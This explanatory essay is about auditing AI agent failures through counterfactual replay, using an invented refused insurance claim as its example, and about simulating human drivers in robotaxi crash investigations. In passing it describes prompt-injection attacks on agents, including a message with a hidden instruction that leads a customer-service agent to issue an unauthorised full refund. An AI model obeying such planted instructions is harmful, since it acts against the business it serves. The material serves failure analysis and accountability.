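Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome does little, judging by Fischhoff's experiment. Withholding it should work better, because reviewers can't be influenced by an injury they don't know about. The 31-point shift among anaesthetists suggests how large the improvement could be. But some knowledge of the outcome helps reviewers find the error. On TraceElephant, AI step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1% when the reader didn't have the correct answer to the task. In the refused claim, the auditor could hide the complaint and the claimant's later illness until the reviewer has recorded a judgement on each step. The reviewer still needs to know that the agent refused the claim.

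A second reviewer helps if the two work separately. If each finds 60% of errors and they miss different ones at random, together they find 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). In practice they will tend to miss the same subtle errors, so the gain will be smaller. Discussing the case afterwards may add little. In *Discussion Between Reviewers Does Not Improve Reliability of Peer Review of Hospital Quality* (Hofer, Bernstein and colleagues, 2000), 13 doctors judged whether medical care had caused patients' complications. Discussion raised reliability within a pair from 0.46 to 0.71, but between different pairs only from 0.36 to 0.40, so the partners had mostly learned to agree with each other. An auditor should therefore keep both original judgements in the file, along with any the reviewers later agreed on.

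AI models can provide a cheap second opinion, but their answers aren't always consistent. Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna twice about the same 62 failed runs, and it named the same step both times in 74% of them. Different models agreed in 62% of comparisons. Agreement between models doesn't prove that a step mattered, and Canale and Soulis found that models rank differently when judged by whether each model's proposed correction works in a re-run.

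Fixed questions have decent support, particularly when they make the reviewer consider alternatives. Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, found that neuropsychologists who knew the supposedly correct diagnosis showed less hindsight bias if they first wrote down a reason for each possible diagnosis. An auditor could require one piece of evidence for every explanation on the list before anyone chooses between them. The form should also define the decisive step, because a one-sentence definition changed the AI judge's score so much. However, a shared definition mainly makes reviewers consistent. If it always blames the last person to approve, reviewers will agree and their kappa will be high even when the error happened elsewhere.

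AI assistance can help if a person checks each point against the evidence. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found that an AI model caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but also invented some. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones. Code is easier to check than a log because a reviewer can often run it.

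Asking the model for a shortlist may be better than asking for a single answer. On one part of TraceElephant, Jin and colleagues' method ranked the labelled step first in 36% of cases and among its top five in 78%. Many of those logs are short, so five guesses cover much of the run. The advantage would probably be smaller on a log of 150 steps. For the refused claim, it is safest for a reviewer to read the full trace and write down a suspected step before seeing the model's shortlist. The model can then list its suggestions with the log entry that supports each one, and the reviewer can record any change of mind and the reason for it.

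## Re-running a decision to test what caused it

The log of the refused claim shows that the agent received the old 2021 policy before it drafted the refusal. A log covers only the run that happened, so it can't show whether the policy caused the refusal or the agent would have refused anyway.

An auditor who searches the log of a failed run for a mistake may well find one that looks like the cause but made no difference, because successful runs contain mistakes too. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) used an AI model to search 1,828 runs by teams of AI agents for local mistakes that didn't decide the outcome on their own. The model found at least one in 75% of the failed runs and in 54% of the successful ones.

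Reading many logs doesn't remove the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined a collection of simulated attacks on AI agents, in which the harmful instruction reached the agent either through an outside service or through local files and memory. Services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but the people who built the collection had also used that route in 84.6% of the tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify. After adjustment for the type of attack, the odds ratio was 1.15 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02), so the data don't show that either route is more dangerous. Similarly, an insurer that found that 85% of its refusals relied on the 2021 policy would still need to know how many of its approvals relied on it.

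Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who claims something in an agent's history caused its action should support the claim with an experiment. The experimenter restores the same agent to the same point, changes only the suspected cause, and lets the agent continue.

### Restoring, changing and continuing

For the refused claim, the auditor restores the system to 09:14:06, when the search result arrives, and replaces the 2021 policy with the current one. The agent then continues on its own until it drafts a decision. The auditor does this 50 times, and another 50 times with the 2021 policy left in place. If the share of refusals differs between the two sets by more than chance would explain, the policy version affected how likely the agent was to refuse the claim.

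A replay re-runs a recorded decision from a restored earlier state. A counterfactual test is a replay in which the auditor changes one thing. The auditor needs many runs because the model's output is partly random, so a single approval might be due to chance.

If somebody saved a copy of the whole system at the right moment, the auditor can restore that copy. Otherwise the auditor has to rebuild the state from the log. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this called SymTrace. It restarts the agent's software from the beginning and intercepts each request the software makes to a model or a tool. If the request matches the recorded one, SymTrace returns the recorded answer, so the software repeats the same steps without the model making any new choices. If a request doesn't match, the replay stops. At the step under test, SymTrace applies the change and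 sends all later requests to the real model and tools.

Changing only one thing takes some care. If the auditor puts the current policy into the context window but leaves the old one in the archive, an agent that searches again will retrieve the old one. The agent may also ask a question in the replay that it didn't ask in the original run, and the log will have no answer to it. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, advises setting a rule for such requests before the experiment starts. The auditor should also use copies of the tools, because replays connected to the insurer's real systems could send the claimant 50 more refusal letters.

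In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat every explanation drawn from a log as an untested hypothesis. Their software edits the plan or instruction at the suspected step, keeps everything before it, and lets the agents continue. If the run now succeeds, that supports the hypothesis. Another failure counts against it only if the agents carried out the edited plan or instruction. Ma and colleagues could confirm or reject 30% to 60% of their hypotheses, depending on task difficulty, and the remaining tests were inconclusive.

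### Why two replays differ

Most of the variation between replays is deliberate and depends on the temperature setting. If the model gives text fragment i a score of zᵢ, the software picks it at temperature T with probability

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

Suppose the only possible fragments are "refuse", with a score of 2, and "approve", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "refuse" 73% of the time. At 0.5, the share rises to 88%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

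A model at temperature zero should always give the same answer, but models that run on another company's servers often don't. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives two reasons. The server processes several customers' requests together, and the other requests in the batch can affect the result. Successive requests may also go to different chips. Both can change the result, largely because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different score. According to *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the older hosted model gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, while a small Llama model did so less than a tenth of the time.

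*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that hardware and batch effects were negligible for fragments with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A single changed fragment can alter the rest of the run, because everything the model writes afterwards depends on the text before it. An auditor should therefore expect replays to vary most when the original decision was close.

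Tools can also respond differently during a replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia answered the original request normally but returned a "too many requests" error when the replay repeated it.

Luan and colleagues measured how often 536 failures recurred in three attempts with each method. The failures came from three agent systems, all using a DeepSeek model at temperature zero, and an AI model judged whether each new run failed in the same way. Complete re-runs reproduced the failure 68% of the time, and SymTrace replays 81%. All three attempts reproduced it in 41% of cases with complete re-runs and 52% with SymTrace. The improvement was modest partly because SymTrace usually had only two or three recorded steps to reuse before the failure. It was about 10 percentage points in those cases, but about 26 when there were nine or more recorded steps.

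Successes were also unstable. Luan and colleagues re-ran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 failed at least once. If the software company re-runs the refused claim once and gets an approval, it learns very little about what went wrong.

How much two runs differ also depends on what the auditor compares. Khatchadourian lists the final decision, the set of tools used, their order, the inputs to each tool, and the results. In tests on invented financial cases, one Claude model gave the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. On one case, a trade recorded with a negative price, the decision was to quarantine the record in all three runs, but the model called the tool for alerting a human in only one.

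The number of runs affects these figures too. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73%, and eight runs with probability 0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸ = 43%. An agreement rate therefore means little unless the tester states the number of runs.

Perfect agreement between runs doesn't show that a decision was sound. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent may repeat a decision because it overlooks the same fact each time. For example, an agent that refuses the claim in 50 runs out of 50 may be missing the policy's date in every run.

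### Checking a restored copy against the original run

A counterfactual test can be no more reliable than the restored state it starts from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how a restored copy can pass a careful check and still be wrong.

In one experiment, researchers used a test environment in which tools fail at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. They replaced the AI model with a fixed script so that the model's own randomness couldn't affect the results. They saved the environment in 24 states, made five copies of each, and confirmed with hashes that the copies were identical. They then let the copies run and compared them with the original run, which had continued without interruption. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 at the 20% rate.

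The reason was the random numbers, which come in a series fixed by the seed. Suppose the series begins 7, 2, 9, 4, and the live run has used the first two numbers when someone saves its state. The live run continues with 9, but each copy starts the series again at 7. The tool failures therefore happen at the same points in every copy, but at different points in the live run. The hashes couldn't reveal this because the saved state didn't include the position in the series. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position as well, the copies matched the live run in all 24 states.

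Comparing copies with each other is therefore a poor check. The auditor needs to compare an unchanged copy with the original run, or with a state rebuilt by replaying the recorded steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call the measured rate of agreement a replay certificate, and say researchers should report one before drawing conclusions from a replay. None of the earlier methods they examined included this step.

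How closely re-runs must match the original depends on what the auditor wants to claim. An auditor who wants to say what would have happened in one particular run, with the same luck, needs exact replay, in which an unchanged copy repeats the original in every detail. An auditor who wants to say how often an outcome would occur only needs unchanged copies to produce the same outcomes at the same rates as the live system, within a margin set beforehand. In that case the auditor must let the randomness vary, because 50 copies with the same seed and everything else controlled would repeat one run 50 times.

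Exact replay may be impossible with a hosted model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent repeated requests with the same seed to a model on another company's servers, and none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. A model they ran themselves reproduced its answers for all 34 calls. Four pairs is a very small sample, and the host may have ignored the seed, but the result fits the other evidence on hosted models.

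It is less clear how much an imperfect copy affects the result. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, the final result never changed, even where the copies departed from the live run, because the script kept retrying failed tools until they worked. They didn't measure whether such differences would affect an agent run by a real model. Another test environment had a more worrying fault. Restoring its database had no effect because the software kept using an older copy in memory, and no error message appeared. An auditor who swapped the insurer's policy document in such a system could unknowingly test the old document twice.

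An auditor of the refused claim has only one original outcome to compare with the replays. Replaying a few hundred other claims from the same week without changing anything would help. If the insurer's records show that the agent refused 12% of those claims originally, but the restored agent refuses 30% of them, something about the restored system is wrong, and the auditor should find out what before testing the policy document.

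### The last step at which the outcome was open

An auditor may not know which step to test. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) proposes testing every step by letting the model choose again.

Shah treats a run as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each produced from earlier ones and some randomness. At step k, the agent has in front of it a state sₖ, which consists of its instructions, its tools and all the text so far. It takes an action aₖ, receives a result oₖ, and goes on to the next step, until the run ends in an outcome y that the tester scores between 0 and 1. An intervention sets one of these variables by hand, and the agent then decides everything after it afresh. Shah defines five:

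| Intervention | What the tester does at step k | Example from the refused claim |
|---|---|---|
| Re-draw | Lets the same model choose again from the same text | The agent drafts the decision again |
| Action | Forces a particular action | The agent asks the claimant what the answer meant |
| Observation | Replaces a tool's result | The search returns the current policy |
| Context | Edits the earlier text | The form contains a clear answer |
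| Policy | Uses a different model from this step on | A newer model drafts the decision |

("Policy" here is the technical term for whatever chooses an agent's actions, and has nothing to do with insurance.)

The tester takes each step in turn, keeps everything before it unchanged, re-draws the step many times, and counts how often the bad outcome returns. A step seems important if the bad outcome often doesn't return.

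But re-drawing an early step also means re-drawing every step after it. Shah's example is a customer-service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund, and writes a polite confirmation. With invented figures, the test might give:

| Step re-drawn | Bad refunds in 100 continuations | Change from the original run |
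|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40 | −60 points |
| Decide to refund | 40 | −60 points |
| Issue the refund | 100 | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100 | 0 |

Re-drawing the lookup made refunds rarer only because the agent then had to make the decision again. The lookup itself made no difference, even though it appears to matter as much as the decision. Shah therefore places the cause at the latest step where re-drawing still changes the outcome, meaning that the confidence interval for the change excludes zero. In the table, this is the decision to refund, because the agent is already committed by the later steps.

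This rule finds the last chance to avoid the outcome, which may not be what an auditor means by the cause. Suppose the auditor could re-draw the employee's decision to approve the draft refusing the claim, and the employee would sometimes have sent the draft back. The rule would then place the cause at the approval, whatever the agent had done before.

Re-drawing can also hide a cause that has the same effect nearly every time. If the 2021 policy leads the model to refuse in 92% of runs, re-drawing the draft changes the outcome in only 8% of them, so the step looks unimportant. The policy's effect shows only when the auditor replaces the document (the "observation" intervention). An auditor who gets a small effect from re-drawing should check whether something in the text pushed the model towards the same choice each time.

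The evidence for the method is thin. Shah tested it on two artificial models whose causes he had planted. The method found the decisive step in a three-step model that had only one. In the other model, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and testing one step at a time gave the two steps shares of responsibility that added up to more than the whole. Shah handles such cases with Shapley values, which divide credit among several causes. The demonstrations used simulated tools, and Shah does not cover real tools with side effects. The measured effect of a step also includes everything that later steps do in response to it, and isolating the step's own contribution would require using the same random draws in every branch of the run. Shah's software reports how often replayed actions match the originals, but as Pakhomov and Nijkamp note, the paper gives no figure. Nobody has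 yet shown that the method finds the right step in failures of real agents whose cause is known.

### Comparing a repair with doing nothing

Suppose an auditor corrects a step, lets the agent continue, and the run succeeds. The correction may have caused the success, but the agent might also have succeeded on a second try without it. To tell the difference, the auditor needs a control, which is a replay from the same step with nothing changed.

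Huang and colleagues ran this comparison on seven combinations of agent system and task. Replaying failed runs with no change rescued between 1.0% and 42.1% of them, depending on the combination. For one system answering general-knowledge questions, correcting a mistake raised the rescue rate from 1.0% to 42.0%, so the corrections clearly worked. When the same system solved school mathematics problems, the rate rose only from 42.1% to 49.4%, and the interval for the difference ran from −3.0 to 17.7 percentage points. Without the unchanged replays for comparison, the mathematics corrections would have looked more successful than the general-knowledge ones.

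Allowing several attempts makes the problem worse. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as responsible for a failure if any one of three replacements leads to success, and it has no placebo. If unchanged replays succeed 42.1% of the time, at least one of three would succeed 1 − 0.579³ = 81% of the time with nothing corrected. *CausalFlow* reports repairing 42.7% of 1,299 failed runs, but on three of its four sets of tasks, an AI model predicted whether a repair would work and nobody executed it.

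A re-run can even succeed with the original fault still in it. One of Luan and colleagues' agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but it couldn't get the weather data from the web pages it opened. In a complete re-run, the agent again failed to get the data and answered 30% based on general historical patterns. That happened to be right, and the automatic grader accepted it.

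The most careful use of a placebo so far is *ReplayRCA*, the benchmark on which Canale and Soulis found that AI models often disagree about the decisive step. An AI model reads a failed run, chooses one step, and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the run to just before that step by repeating every recorded action, and checks that each result matches the record exactly. The original agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action. The score, called causal repair, is

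causal repair = (successes after the replacement ÷ 5) − (successes after the original action ÷ 5).

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs after the replacement and in one of five after its original action, the score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, or +60 percentage points.

The failures come from a simulated online shop, where small AI models had to pay compensation for late deliveries or handle product recalls. The tasks contained traps, including an outdated policy document in many of them. Canale and Soulis kept 62 failures that the agents rarely avoided on a second try. They then tested 13 AI models as investigators:

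| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Best score (Grok 4.7) | +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63 |
| Lowest score (Claude Haiku 5.5) | +32.3 points |
| Failures that no model repaired | 5 of 62 |
| Success after replaying the agent's own action at a random step | 27.7% |

The placebo kept many successes from being wrongly credited to a changed action. Replaying the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. At the steps the models chose, the rate was lower, between 0% and 19% depending on how far into the run the step was.

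The ranking means little, because none of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15 points when Canale and Soulis raised its setting. A safer conclusion is that current models can repair perhaps half of such failures with a single action. Always choosing the last step doesn't work well here, although it does on some benchmarks that score answers against human labels. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1.

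These results may not carry over to an audit. The benchmark includes only failures that tend to recur, whereas an audited decision may have been a one-off. Five continuations are also too few for a single case. If an agent succeeds in five of five runs after a correction and in one of five without it, the 95% intervals for the success rates are 57% to 100% and 4% to 62%, which overlap. Averaging over 62 failures reduces this uncertainty in the benchmark, but an auditor with one refused claim has to re-run the decision many more times.

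### Why a successful repair may miss the original cause

A failure can often be avoided at several points. In an example from Canale and Soulis, an agent doesn't read the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. An investigator could make the agent read the policy at step 5 or correct the amount at step 40. Either repair works and gets full credit, but only the first addresses the original mistake.

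In one of the study's runs, the agent's email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models replaced the email at step 43, and seven of those nine replacements worked all five times, compared with one time in five for the placebo. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which worked three times in five, compared with none for the placebo. The replays show that either change could have prevented the failure, but not which step the failure came from.

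Ma and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they re-examined 29 failed runs from the Who&When benchmark. They judged the labelled cause uncertain in 14 of them, most often because the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake, and correcting any one attempt might have been enough for the run to succeed.

Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *SIRCA* that investigators who look only at a step's effect on the final outcome will struggle to distinguish the step that introduced an error from the steps that passed it on. Their method starts from a user's complaint and works backwards through the log, labelling each relevant step as the origin of the error, a step that passed it on, or the place where it became visible. This suits an audit that begins with a complaint, but the method never re-runs anything. An AI model judges whether a proposed repair would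 have worked, so the result is still a hypothesis. An auditor could use such a method to choose which steps to replay.

Some repairs give no evidence about the cause. If the auditor forces the agent to approve the refused claim, the refusal disappears every time, whatever led to it. A useful test changes something that came before the decision and leaves the decision to the agent.

### Re-running the refused claim

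Suppose the insurer logged the full context window, kept a copy of the document archive, and can still use the same version of the model. The auditor restores the claim to the moment the search result arrives and lets the agent continue 50 times with the 2021 policy and 50 times with the current one. In this invented example, the results are:

| Policy document in the replay | Refusals | Rate | 95% interval |
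|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 edition, as in the original run | 46 of 50 | 92% | 81% to 97% |
| Current edition | 3 of 50 | 6% | 2% to 16% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than simpler ones when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. For an observed rate p in n runs, with z = 1.96, the two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

The 50 runs with the 2021 edition are the control. The agent refused the claim in nearly all of them, so its original refusal was not a fluke. Switching to the current edition lowered the refusal rate by 86 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 71 to 92. Apart from chance, only the edition differed between the two sets of runs, so the auditor can conclude that the change of edition caused the drop.

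The auditor can also estimate the minimum probability that the claimant's own refusal depended on the old policy. In 100 runs, the agent would refuse about 92 times with the old policy and about 6 times with the current one. Even if those 6 refusals would have happened under either policy, the other 86 depended on the old one. The probability that the claimant's refusal was one of these is therefore at least 86 ÷ 92, or about 93%. With the least favourable ends of the two intervals, the minimum is still about 80%. This assumes that the restored system behaves like the one that made the decision.

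A smaller effect would take many more runs to detect. If the current policy lowered the refusal rate only from 92% to 80%, the auditor would need about 130 runs with each document to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

The test shows that the document mattered, but other things may have mattered as well. The agent might have needed both the old terms and the ambiguous answer to refuse, in which case changing either one would have prevented the refusal. The two documents also differ in more than their terms, since the current one may be shorter or better laid out. More replays could separate these possibilities:

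| Question | Change to make in the replay |
|---|---|
| Would a visible date have been enough? | Keep the 2021 policy and add its expiry date at the top |
| Did the ambiguous answer matter too? | Keep the 2021 policy and make the answer clear |
| Was it the terms or the layout? | Put the 2021 terms into the current policy's layout |
| Does a newer model make the same mistake? | Keep everything and change the model |

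The first of these is probably the most useful to the insurer and the software company. If the agent still refuses when the expiry date is at the top of the document, the fault lies in how the agent uses dates. If it stops refusing, they can then check whether the date was missing from the original context window and, if so, what removed it.

A replay that starts at 09:14:06 can't show why the 2021 policy was still in the archive, because the cause was earlier and outside the agent's run. The auditor would have to ask whoever maintained the archive. The replays also don't show that the claimant should have been paid. The agent didn't refuse the claim in 47 of 50 runs with the current policy, but in those runs it may have approved a claim that the policy excludes, or passed the decision to a person.

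The employee's approval is the hardest part to test, because the auditor can't recreate the employee's state of mind at 10:02:40 and the employee now knows about the complaint. The auditor could show the same draft to 50 other employees, mixed in with ordinary work, and count how many approve it within a few seconds. That would indicate how a typical reviewer at this insurer behaves, but it couldn't establish what this employee would have done with a different draft or more time.

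## Simulating what a human driver would have done in a crash

The auditor of the refused claim can't re-run the decision of the employee who approved it. Investigators have a similar problem when a driverless car hits someone. They want to know whether a competent human driver would have avoided the collision. No human was driving, so they simulate one. They use simulation more than people who judge AI systems in other fields, largely because the car records its surroundings in detail and the physics of braking is simple.

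Investigators recover the car's sensor recordings, its speed and braking data, and any outside video. They use these to rebuild the scene: where everyone was, how fast they were moving and what blocked their view. They then replace the automated driver with a model of an attentive human and simulate how it would brake or steer. They compare the two outcomes, usually by impact speed or risk of injury. Investigators can find mistakes in the rebuilt scene by checking it against video and marks on the road, but they have no evidence from the site that can confirm how a human driver would have responded.

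### What the data showed in Tempe

Data recovered from the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe showed why the software failed to predict Elaine Herzberg's path. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her movement to predict from. Its design also did not account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

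The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when it identified the woman as a bicycle moving into the car's path. It did not brake for the next second because Uber had built in a delay to avoid reacting to false alarms.

The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Streetsblog (2019) reported that Uber's Arizona test team had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff, and that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one five months before the crash.

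Uber ran its own simulation and told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune (2019). That suggests better software could have prevented the death, but Uber's engineers had revised the software knowing how this crash happened.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has developed the best-documented model of a human driver for this purpose, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). A conflict here is a situation that will end in a collision unless someone brakes or steers urgently. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe the model in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* as a consistently attentive driver who doesn't exist in the human population.

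NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear. For each type of conflict, Waymo defines what a driver would expect at first (the car ahead will keep moving) and the surprising alternative (it is braking hard). People then mark two moments in the recording, following written rules: the first evidence of the surprise, and the point at which the evidence is complete. The time between them is the ramp-up time. Waymo fits a straight line to data from human drivers who were watching the road:

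response time = a + b × ramp-up time.

The model responds faster to a sudden danger than to one that develops gradually. Once it responds, its braking increases by 30 m/s² each second up to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², which it reaches after about 0.28 seconds. It can also swerve while braking. Waymo took the braking values from recordings of human crashes and near-crashes.

A simpler reference driver would have a fixed reaction time, as in the international regulation on automated lane-keeping. According to *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of research on drivers' timing, one such model started braking later than real drivers in near misses. That makes the model too easy for an automated car to beat, which is a good reason to let the response time vary.

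### The reconstructed crashes in Chandler

Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, tested the model on fatal crashes between human drivers and other road users in Chandler, Arizona. There were 107 such crashes from 2008 to 2017, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing that Waymo would use the results. The researchers then excluded vehicles and roads unsuited to Waymo's software, which left 72 crashes.

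The researchers put Waymo's software in the place of 91 of the people involved. Of these, 52 had made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light. The software didn't make that move in any of the 52 simulations, and no crash followed. The other 39 had to respond to someone else's move. In three of those cases another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind, which it could do nothing about. In 20 the software avoided the crash without emergency action, for example by slowing early. The remaining 16 required urgent braking or steering, so the researchers ran them again with NIEON taking over when the conflict began:

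| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Prevented at intersections, out of 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Prevented in pedestrian, cyclist and head-on conflicts, out of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Reduction in risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

The software prevented two more collisions than NIEON, both at intersections. In three of its six collisions, NIEON hadn't started to brake or steer before impact, and Scanlon and colleagues name earlier response as the main reason the software did better. The version they prepared for the engineering society SAE International in 2026 reports the same totals.

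The study shows that, in simulation, the software handles these emergencies at least as well as the reference driver. The study can't reveal crashes that only an automated car would cause, because every case began with human mistakes. The researchers also used a single reconstruction of each crash, although the police records varied in quality, and mostly left out surrounding traffic.

### The Santa Monica collision

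On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

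Outsiders can check some of this. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video from the school and the car, confirms the 17 mph and the braking but gives no impact speed. According to the opening notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB instead describes five cars queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed between it and the SUV in front. A driver who knows the area might well expect children to get out of cars queuing outside a school.

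Waymo's post doesn't include the assumptions behind the 14 mph estimate. To reproduce it, an outsider would need to know how far away the girl was when she became visible, when the model started counting the driver's response time and how long that response time was. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video (*Robot vs. human*, 2026). NHTSA asked the company for video from 30 seconds before contact, all related simulations and its view of the causes. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but not the answers, which appear to be redacted. The public therefore can't test the claim, though federal investigators may be able to.

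Neither federal agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026. NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation on 28 January, and the NTSB was still determining the probable cause in March. If the NTSB takes as long as it did over Tempe, its final report will come out around September 2027. The recall query that NHTSA opened in November into 2,895 Waymo vehicles is a separate matter, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

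### What half a second does to the impact

A rough calculation shows how much the 14 mph depends on response time. Suppose a car is travelling at speed v when a child appears d metres ahead. The driver takes t seconds to respond and then brakes with deceleration a. The car covers vt metres before braking starts, so

impact speed = √(v² − 2a(d − vt)).

If the amount under the root is negative, the car stops in time. If vt is greater than d, the car reaches the child before the driver brakes at all. With v at 17 mph (7.6 m/s), a at NIEON's maximum of 8.3 m/s² and an invented distance of 7 metres, the results are:

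| Response time | Distance left for braking | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 3.2 m | 5 mph |
| 0.75 seconds | 1.3 m | 13 mph |
| 1 second | none | 17 mph |

Half a second makes so much difference because the car travels 3.8 metres in that time and needs only 3.5 metres to stop once it brakes. The calculation assumes the brakes work at full force immediately. NIEON's braking builds up gradually, which has about the same effect as adding 0.14 seconds to the response time.

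The formula also works on Waymo's own figures. Suppose the car and the imaginary human brake equally hard and hit the girl at the same spot. The human needs about 1.1 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph, and the car needs about 3 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph. Given the time it takes to cover the extra 1.9 metres at 17 mph, Waymo's claim implies that its car braked about a quarter of a second sooner than an attentive human would have.

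Waymo's advantage would disappear if the human responded a quarter of a second faster than Waymo assumed, while a response a quarter of a second slower would mean the girl was hit at the full 17 mph. When the response time should start is also debatable. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) notes that in real traffic there is often no clear event to "start the clock". In Santa Monica, the clock could start when any part of the girl became visible or when it became clear that she wouldn't stop. Waymo may have chosen sensibly, but a range would be more informative than a single figure of 14 mph, which hides how sensitive the result is to these assumptions.

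### Which human to compare with

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, objects that the comparison starts too late. The NIEON simulation starts when the conflict begins, using the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues that the right comparison is with a careful and competent driver, who adjusts to visible risks before a child appears.

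The same calculation supports him. With 7 metres to go and a response time of 0.75 seconds, a driver at 17 mph hits the child at 13 mph. With the same distance and response time, a driver who has already slowed to 12 mph stops more than a metre short.

Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison covers only what happens after a conflict has emerged, and that judging the earlier driving would need another reference model. In one of their cases, for example, NIEON inherited a speed equal to the limit, while the human in the original crash had been driving slightly slower, and the simulated crash carried a higher risk of serious injury than the real one. Inherited conditions would similarly distort an audit of the refused claim. A model employee who received only the outdated policy the agent had retrieved would probably refuse the claim too, which would make the agent look blameless.

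NHTSA is examining the broader question of whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, including whether it kept to the speed limits (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the car had just turned from a stop sign, and it could have left the slower zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph with ordinary acceleration. The speed log would show whether it was speeding.

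KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports a reply to Waymo's critics, that its cars obey speed limits many people ignore near schools. This is a fair point if Waymo is compared with an average driver, but Koopman compares it with a careful one. The Chandler results are also some evidence of caution, since Waymo's software avoided 20 of the 36 avoidable crashes in the responding role without any emergency action. But they don't show how cautious the software was on this street.

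Even with the starting speed settled, the choice of reference driver can decide the result. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo can make NIEON stricter or more lenient by changing *a*, the constant in the response-time formula, which is roughly like choosing people with faster or slower reactions. Waymo can reasonably reply that it chose a demanding standard, because real drivers get tired and look at their phones. Still, a company shouldn't choose the setting after a crash it wants to explain. A regulator could fix the reference driver in advance and require results for several response times and starting speeds.

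Waymo also owns the simulator, the software and most of the data. The outside reconstructions in Chandler and the published braking values partly address this concern. The researchers also ran Waymo's software with unusually long processing delays, which put it at a disadvantage. But peer review of the method doesn't verify the measurements Waymo used in it for Santa Monica.

### When the account is incomplete

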